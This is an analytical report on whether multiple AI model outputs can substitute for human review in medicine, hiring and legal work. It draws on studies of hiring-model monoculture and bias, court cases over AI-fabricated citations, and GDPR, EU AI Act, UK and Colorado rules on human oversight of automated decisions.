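None of these trials or pilots tests whether several runs of a general language model can do a clinician's job. In MASAI, specialised software determined which scans needed a second radiologist. Utah's pilots gradually reduce physician review of a single company's system. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reports on a study in which an AI tool checked the notes of clinicians in Nairobi.

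Doctronic's pilot comes closest to replacing human review with repeated AI outputs. Its proposal describes several AI components working together and a language model that reviews every patient conversation for quality and safety. Once physicians review only a sample, that model will be the only reviewer of most conversations. Yet the agreement's benchmarks do not include how often the model catches errors that a physician would have caught.

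The first stage would be a good time to test this, because a physician reviews every case anyway. She could record her decision before seeing the software's. The company could run its model five times on the same case and also give the case to a panel of other models. The state could then count the unsafe renewals that every output approved. Even if it found none in 250 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

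## Simulations, audits and lawsuits in hiring

The breast-screening trials could count many missed cancers because doctors diagnosed them later. Employers have no comparable record of their hiring mistakes. If the employer with 65 applications hires one finance director, it learns how she performs but not how the other 64 would have done. If she does well, the model's shortlist looks sound, even if it left out two better candidates. People also often disagree about which candidate is best.

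Researchers therefore use substitutes, comparing a model's scores with human ratings of the same CVs or comparing how often different groups of applicants get through.

### Twenty models and 60 CVs

Besides studying leaderboards, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon rate how well 60 real CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Each model scored all 1,800 pairs from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's score and their own as the model's error.

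These errors correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. By the formula for effective votes, five such models count as 1.4 independent votes, and a panel of any size counts as at most about 1.5. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

The 0.65 probably overstates how much the models have in common, because the researchers measured every model's errors against the same human ratings. If they rated a CV 5 when it deserved a 7, every accurate model's score would appear two points too high. The human ratings were also only opinions about fit, and no employer used them to hire anyone. The best model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 and the worst model's at 0.30. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier.

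### When many employers use similar models

A wrongful rejection does more harm if the next employer repeats it. To estimate how often that might happen, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm has the same job description, ranks all the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

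| How the 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen model | About 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

The last row follows from the set-up, since firms with identical rankings all interview the same quarter of applicants. In the middle row, applying to 20 firms gave an applicant about the same chance of an interview as applying to five or six firms that ranked applicants independently.

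Not all of that 20% were mistakes. Twenty perfect recruiters with the same job description would also all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the rest. The CVs came from three fields, so two thirds of the applicants for any job had a background in another field, and some of them probably didn't deserve an interview. The simulation is better evidence that a variety of models gives applicants fewer separate chances than the number of employers suggests.

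Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that it can hurt employers, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. Suppose two firms share a ranking that wrongly puts the best candidate third. The first firm hires the top name and the second hires the next, so neither hires her. If the second firm had assessed the candidates itself, it might have recognized her as the best. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that applicants can be harmed too. An arbitrary rejection does limited harm if other employers judge the applicant differently, but if they all use software with the same quirk, that quirk can keep the applicant out of work altogether.

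Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the CV experiment, answered in 2024 that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Firms still have to fill their posts, so about as many people find work either way. When firms share a ranking, the people at the top can choose among several offers, and the firms they turn down make offers to the next people on the list.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one post. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms chose at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, but with one shared model she was only about twice as likely. That would help people who don't have time to send dozens of applications.

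But this measure of satisfaction covers only the people who found a job. In every version of the simulation, half of the applicants did not. If employers keep the same software for the next round of hiring, the people it undervalues will tend to lose again, and they gain nothing when other applicants can choose among offers. Peng and Garg's argument is a good reply to the claim that monoculture makes applicants worse off as a group, but it does not resolve Creel and Hellman's concern about the individual who is wrongly rejected everywhere.

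Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared a single model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best with the newest model from each developer. These models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but in this simulation their greater accuracy mattered more than variety.

### Selection rates by race at 156 employers

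In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real recommendations from the company pymetrics. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model trained on the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff then either recommends the applicant or does not. It is not a language model and does not read CVs. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

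American guidelines on employment discrimination use a "four-fifths rule". A selection process has *adverse impact* on a group if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule. The researchers then applied the rule to each position separately.

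| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra applications recommended at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling can hide these differences because a high rate for one job offsets a low rate for another. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' own summary, gives an example in which software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and the average looks fair. Bommasani and colleagues add that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow this kind of pooling. Employers should therefore ask vendors for selection rates for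 each job they want to fill.

The study attracted attention in California, where regulators were already stressing that discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the roughly 40,000 extra applications as coming from "qualified" candidates, but the researchers had no measure of qualifications. Stanford HAI's summary also gives 26% as the share of Black *applicants* who applied to the affected positions, but in the paper this is the share of *applications*, and the share of applicants is higher.

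Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but does not by itself make a practice illegal. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory method would have served the employers equally well. But they probably missed some cases of adverse impact, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 people reported it. The company had also tried to remove bias from each model before using it, so a vendor's assurance that it has done this is not enough to rule out adverse impact.

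In the same data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers did a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would predict.

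They contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, where the rejections looked independent. But those fictional applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates, so the contrast does not prove that shared software caused the excess.

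A further test makes general unsuitability a less convincing explanation. The researchers obtained scores for 939 applicants from 495 of the company's models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants choosing at random from a realistic range of jobs would have needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

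### Why repeating a biased score keeps the bias

The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, and a given model always produces the same score from the same results. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer. An applicant to two employers that share a model would therefore get the same score from both within that period, rather than two separate assessments. Running the model five times on her results would also produce five identical scores.

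A language model's scores vary more, but averaging them can make unequal treatment worse for people near the cut-off. Suppose two equally qualified applicants need a score of 70. The first averages 71. The model marks the second down two points for something irrelevant to the job, so she averages 69. Individual runs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Runs averaged | First applicant passes | Second applicant passes | Ratio |
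|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 0.30 |
| 25 | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |

In a single run, random variation often lifts the second applicant's score above the cut-off. Averaging repeated runs removes that variation but keeps the two-point penalty, so the gap between the two applicants' pass rates grows. Across a whole pool the gap would grow much less, because most applicants score well above or below the cut-off.

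An employer can look for such a penalty without knowing who deserves the job. It can take one CV, change only a detail that should not matter, such as the name or the layout, and score both versions many times. Both versions should get the same score, and repeated runs help distinguish a consistent penalty from chance. Chen and Xiao used this kind of comparison to find that a small model often reversed its choice when only the presentation changed. The pymetrics results cannot replace such a test of a language model, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that game-based screening may differ from CV screening.

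### How much recruiters review

The pymetrics positions attracted 2,404 applications each on average, so the software typically did not recommend about 1,000 people per vacancy. Reviewing each of them for one minute would take a recruiter almost 17 hours. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, although they had no data on what recruiters did. They cite research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18 to 31% of the applicants whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. Recruiters may thus overrule software fairly often when there are few applicants but hardly ever when there are thousands.

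*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) proposes letting candidates flag special circumstances in their applications. A recruiter with two hours to spare could start with those files, where she is more likely to find something the software did not take into account.

### Mobley v. Workday

How much recruiters review is also a central dispute in the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software. The lawsuit is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for over 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. He claims that the software blocked him before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

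Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes Mobley's claim that Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact based on race, age and disability, meaning that it disadvantaged some groups whether or not anyone intended it. He argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent, and does not allege that it was his prospective employer.

The court has so far ruled only on whether and how the case can proceed:

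| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The judge dismissed part of the case but let the agent theory go ahead |
| May 2025 | The judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, on a preliminary basis |
| June 2026 | The judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law |

None of these rulings found that the software discriminated. Fennemore's *A New Storm for Employers May Be Forming in the California Sunshine* quotes the first order's description of software that takes part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. That description was Mobley's allegation, which a judge must assume is true at that stage. In the second ruling, the Northern District of California (2025) noted that Workday could ask it to reconsider once there was more evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*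 (2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". The third ruling depended on Workday being headquartered in California, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters and hiring managers at each employer choose whom to reject. It argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained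 no ages. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

One of Workday's arguments is that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply. It would be more informative to compare how often similar older and younger applicants got interviews with the features on and with them off. The missing age data make that difficult, which may hurt the plaintiffs in court but does not show that the software was fair.

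Workday's claim that people made every decision and Mobley's claim that nobody considered him could both be true. Two of the disputed features score how well an application matches a job. If a recruiter sorts 2,000 applications by such a score, opens only the first 50 and fills the post from those, the software has rejected no one, but the other 1,950 applicants have had no human review as defined in this report, because no person read their applications.

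According to Bot Mutiny, the filings do not show whether the software scored any particular applicant or how many people it rejected. An employer could avoid this uncertainty by logging each applicant's score, which applications a recruiter opened, and whether the recruiter saw the score first. The log would at least show which rejected applicants a person had looked at.

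## Benchmark tests and court records in legal work

Researchers can check the answers to many legal questions in statutes or published court decisions, whereas employers rarely learn whether they were right to reject an applicant. Researchers can therefore put such legal questions to a panel of models and count its mistakes. Judges also publish opinions about errors in AI-drafted documents, and some describe how the lawyer had checked the draft.

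### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. Of the questions, 305 were multiple-choice with four options, and the rest asked for a written answer. The models had no internet access. Each model answered every question only once, so the results cover several models but not repeated runs of any one model.

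| Multiple-choice questions | Right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing wrong options at random would match a third of the time. The researchers don't say whether they compared pairs of models or counted the share that chose the most popular wrong option. The second method gives higher figures even for random choices, and gives 100% whenever only one model is wrong.

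Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That is true for a lawyer who already knows which model is best, since Gemini alone answered 19 more questions correctly than the vote did. Three other models also beat the vote. But the vote scored almost ten points higher than the average model, so it would have helped a lawyer who would otherwise have picked one of the 15 models at random. The gain would have been much larger if the models' errors had been independent, because a majority of models this accurate would then have been right about 98% of the time.

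The vote was wrong on 43 questions that at least one model answered correctly, although some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. All 15 models were wrong on another five. Some of these five are weak evidence that the models lacked knowledge, because the researchers describe one as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine, and a third depended on a government resolution that the models had not received. The third kind of failure could still occur in practice if a lawyer forgot to attach a contract.

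### What a lawyer learns from polling chatbots

All 15 models gave the right answer to 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five, so their unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time. But they disagreed on at least 205 questions, and the lawyer would have had to research those herself. Most lawyers would consult perhaps three chatbots, and the study has no figures for groups that small. Three models would agree more often than 15, but their agreement would be weaker evidence.

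A split vote could still save her some work. Models that get the answer wrong mostly give the same wrong answer, so the vote will usually split between two options, and she can look for the rule that decides between them.

No model scored above 0.451 on the 737 questions that needed a written answer, which are closer to what clients ask than questions with four options. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well an answer matches the expert's. Answers lose points for omissions as well as errors, so these scores do not mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. A legal expert and two students assessed 323 answers and judged 42% of them useful to a practising lawyer. Sounding relevant is no reason to trust an answer more, because how directly an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.08).

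The models' citations were also unreliable. GPT-5.4 graded 5,140 references to statutes and other legal rules, and the human checkers agreed with 91% of the faulty-citation verdicts they examined.

| Citation | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| Real rule that does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| Rule that does not exist | 1.6% |

The models ranged from 90% correct for GPT-5.4 itself to 23% for the weakest. Across all of them, checking only whether the cited rule exists would have caught about one in 30 faulty citations.

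### Invented cases in court

The best-known legal failures of AI involve citations to cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

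Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases, which contained 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case normally qualifies only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

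The database held only 712 cases when Ochsner wrote *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and by that December five or six new ones were appearing each day. In 2026, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Lawyers may also have learned to remove invented cases before filing. If they leave in real cases that the AI has misdescribed, a court is less likely to notice.

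### A brief that other chatbots had checked

A California lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used several AI tools to check a brief. His client, Sylvia Noland, was a leasing agent who had sued over unpaid wages and commissions, lost without a trial, and appealed. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) records his account. He said he wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, but did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok.

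The opening brief contained 23 quotations from court decisions, 21 of them fabricated, though most of the cases were real. The brief quoted one real case at length on repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but that decision never mentions summary judgment. Many other citations were to real cases that did not support the point, and a few cases did not exist.

The court found the appeal frivolous and ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000. It also ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and had the clerk send one to the State Bar. Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent sources. The judges accepted that he had not meant to deceive them, but held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. They saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI for legal work. Because Noland apparently knew nothing about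 the fabrications, they considered her arguments anyway but rejected them.

The opposing lawyers also missed the fabrications. They apparently learned of them only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself, and the court cited this when it declined to make him pay them a penalty. Human checking failed here too, even though these lawyers had a strong incentive to find faults in the brief.

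Mixon, the court's managing attorney, concludes that AI cannot verify AI and writes that the platforms "amplified each other's fabrications". The opinion supports only the narrower conclusion that the fabrications remained after the check. It does not establish what Mostafavi asked the other models, whether they could search a legal database, or whether any of them raised a warning. One case also cannot show how often such checks fail, and courts do not hear about invented quotations that lawyers delete after a second chatbot spots them.

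### Rulings that judges signed

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after their staff used AI. An intern working for Julien Neals in New Jersey did legal research with ChatGPT, and the resulting order contained made-up quotations. A clerk working for Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity to help draft an opinion that referred to parties and allegations unrelated to the case. These details come from the judges' letters, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

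Both judges had signed the final rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the judges withdrew the rulings after people involved in the cases pointed out the errors. According to TribLive, the judges said neither ruling had gone through the usual review in their offices. These cases of human sign-off without human review are strong evidence that a signature guarantees little, but they don't show how many invented quotations a judge would catch by comparing a draft with its sources.

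The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes what each judge changed. Neals banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. The printing rule is a particularly good safeguard because nobody can print a case that does not exist, and the reviewer can compare the draft with the real text.

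### Looking up a citation

A database lookup can automate part of this. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. The lookup does not depend on what a language model has learned, so it can expose an invented case even if every model on a panel classifies it as real.

A lookup checks only whether a case exists. Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, warns that someone must still read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the point. In *Noland*, a lookup would have flagged the few invented cases but missed the fake quotations from real ones.

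Lawyers may not fully correct AI fabrications even after learning of them. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Checking that a cited case exists would not reveal that a real case had been described falsely.

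Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether a model can do more of this checking if it can search outside records. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, they planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, modelling the errors on mistakes in real filings. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching.

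| Planted error | Caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|
| Citation that does not exist | 100% |
| Wrong case name | 97.1% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% |

This is better evidence than *Noland* on whether AI can check AI. Both conditions used the same model, so the improvement came from letting it look things up. But even with search, it missed about one in six misrepresentations, the errors a simple lookup can't catch. These are only catch rates, and a lawyer would also need to know how many sound citations the system flags by mistake.

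*Is this Citation on Point?* describes a similar experiment with 14 models. When the researchers replaced the cited case with a different one, the models detected the swap 93% to 100% of the time. A swapped case is probably easier to detect than one that is on the right subject but misdescribed in the brief, as in *Leiske*.

AI legal research tools can give unreliable answers even when they have access to a legal database. Many commercial tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches for relevant documents and a model writes an answer based on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Manrique and colleagues report that the tools tested included Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. These products may have improved since then, but a lawyer who asks one of them to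 confirm a chatbot's answer is getting another AI output and still has to open the cases, even if the tool links to real ones.

Some mistakes involve no false citation. Hicks describes recent research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Some briefs also relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can catch reliance on such decisions. Recognising a harmful concession requires information about the client's needs, which a second model lacks if it is given only the brief.

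### The errors that nobody counts

Charlotin's 2,334 cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The opposing lawyers in *Noland* missed the fabrications, and a less careful court might have too. Changes in the quarterly count could reflect how closely judges check filings as well as how often lawyers make mistakes.

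Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the rate of invalid citations directly by examining citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they found no spike after generative AI spread. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before ChatGPT. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, by contrast, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and reported that the number was growing from year to year.

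Both findings can be true. Suppose lawyers file ten million citations a year and 600,000 of them are defective. If AI added 10,000 invented ones, the defect rate would rise only from 6.0% to 6.1%. That increase would be easy to miss, yet courts would have thousands more defective citations to deal with. Sobel and colleagues also found it very hard to tell AI inventions from human mistakes at this scale.

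The 6% shows that human citation work is far from perfect, and the Princeton researchers' system found more than ten errors in appellate briefs written before language models existed. But many defective citations still lead the reader to the right case, as Sobel and colleagues point out, whereas an invented case can't be found. A law firm that wants to know whether AI has made its work worse could check every citation in random samples of its filings from before and after it adopted the tools, counting harmless typos separately from citations that would mislead a judge.

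## Data protection and employment law on automated decisions

When software rejects a job applicant, the law in Europe and some American states may entitle her to have a person consider her case. This usually depends on how much the software influenced the result, and in many cases the review need only happen after the rejection. Several of these laws also exempt employers from some duties if their recruiters make the decisions themselves rather than merely approve the software's choices, so whether those duties apply depends on what counts as genuine review.

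### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. So a human must either take part before the decision, which keeps it outside Article 22, or be available afterwards if one of these exceptions applies.

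Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For example, if a recruiter approved 200 rejections without opening a file, those rejections would be solely automated decisions.

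The guidelines also accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, so the contract exception could cover the sifting. An employer with 65 applications would find that much harder to argue.

Uber cut off drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

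Using more models does not change how Article 22 applies. If an employer rejects an applicant based on five runs and nobody looks at her file, the decision is as automated as it would be with one run. Another model cannot provide the human intervention that she may request afterwards. A recruiter who makes the decision herself may consult any number of models, but the employer must then be able to show that the recruiter did more than adopt their output.

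### When the score is the decision

One company often produces a score that another acts on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

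The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman an explanation under these rules, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

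The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to a vendor whose scores largely determine whom employers interview. The vendor might then owe duties to applicants with whom it has no contract. Selling the average of five model runs would not change this, since the average is also a score.

The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Even frequent agreement with the score would not prove reliance, since the lender might have made the same decisions without it.

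### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and how organisations use them, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from particular decisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or informs decisions on promotion and dismissal. It also includes software that helps judges research and apply the law, but not software that helps a law firm advise a client.

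Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

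Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. An employer might comply by having a trained recruiter monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still require a person to take part in each rejection. Additional AI outputs cannot replace the recruiter as overseer, because both articles refer to natural persons. The recruiter could use those outputs, for example, to find and open the files on which several runs disagree. But the experiments on reviewers showed that being aware of automation bias does not reliably prevent it, so an employer can meet the training requirement and still have a low catch rate.

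The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, where software identifies a person by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Matching AI outputs cannot satisfy this requirement, however many there are. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

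How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of false matches, and one objection is enough to block action. Together they catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if the same lookalikes fool them both. The Act requires separate verification, but the software's suggestion could still mislead both people because they may be looking at the same proposed match.

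Reports conflict about when the high-risk duties begin. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for the uses on its high-risk list, including hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A proposal does not itself change the law, so an employer should take the date from the current text of Article 113 in the EU's Official Journal rather than from news reports.

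The GDPR applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, plans an action on recruitment in 2027, so employers may have to produce evidence of their human review before then.

### The UK reform

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, without qualifying for one of the three exceptions. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. They therefore still affect hospitals, whose treatment decisions nearly always use health data.

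An organisation that automates a decision must tell the person affected, let them make representations, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement. The government can make regulations on what is meaningful, but review by another model is very unlikely to count as human involvement under any definition.

The reform therefore moves much of the protection from before the decision to after it. That may work when an employer can easily reopen an application, but it is much less useful to an applicant whose request reaches a recruiter after another candidate has signed the contract.

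### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It does not cover legal services, so it gives no rights to a client whose lawyer used a model to assess her claim.

The act applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The act can still cover hiring software when a recruiter makes the final choice, whereas her involvement might take the software outside Article 22.

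Tools that only summarise or organise information for a person can fall outside the law on automated decisions. An employer might therefore ask a model to summarise CVs instead of scoring them. The recruiter would no longer see a score, but a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job could harm her just as much, and the recruiter would have to open the CV to notice the omission.

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. In August, the state's Department of Law was still considering two standards for material influence, according to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) quotes the adopted version, under which a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making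 process".

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer could not rebut it if she had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Staney lists what an employer can use as evidence:

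- The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output.
- She had the time that this reasonably required.
- She had the authority and expertise to conduct her own review.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

This standard demands more than a signature, and an employer can log most of what it covers, such as how long the recruiter spent on each file and what she decided before she saw the score. A second model's score would not be a person's independent review, and the employer would probably have to explain it as another AI output.

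A record of overrides, the last item on the list, shows that recruiters can disagree with the software, but not whether they were right. Employers that want such a record might encourage recruiters to overturn sound recommendations. A test with planted errors would provide better evidence.

Employers could also argue that their recruiters ignore the scores, but a recruiter's assurance of this is weak evidence because people can shift towards recommendations they think are poor. Colorado's presumption puts the burden on the employer, which controls the records that an applicant cannot see.

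### The review that Colorado applicants can request

Colorado does not require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. The employer must give notice that it uses software in the decision, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

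The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. If hiring software recorded that an applicant had no accounting licence when she has one, she can have that corrected, but if it marked her down for the layout of her CV, she has to rely on the human review.

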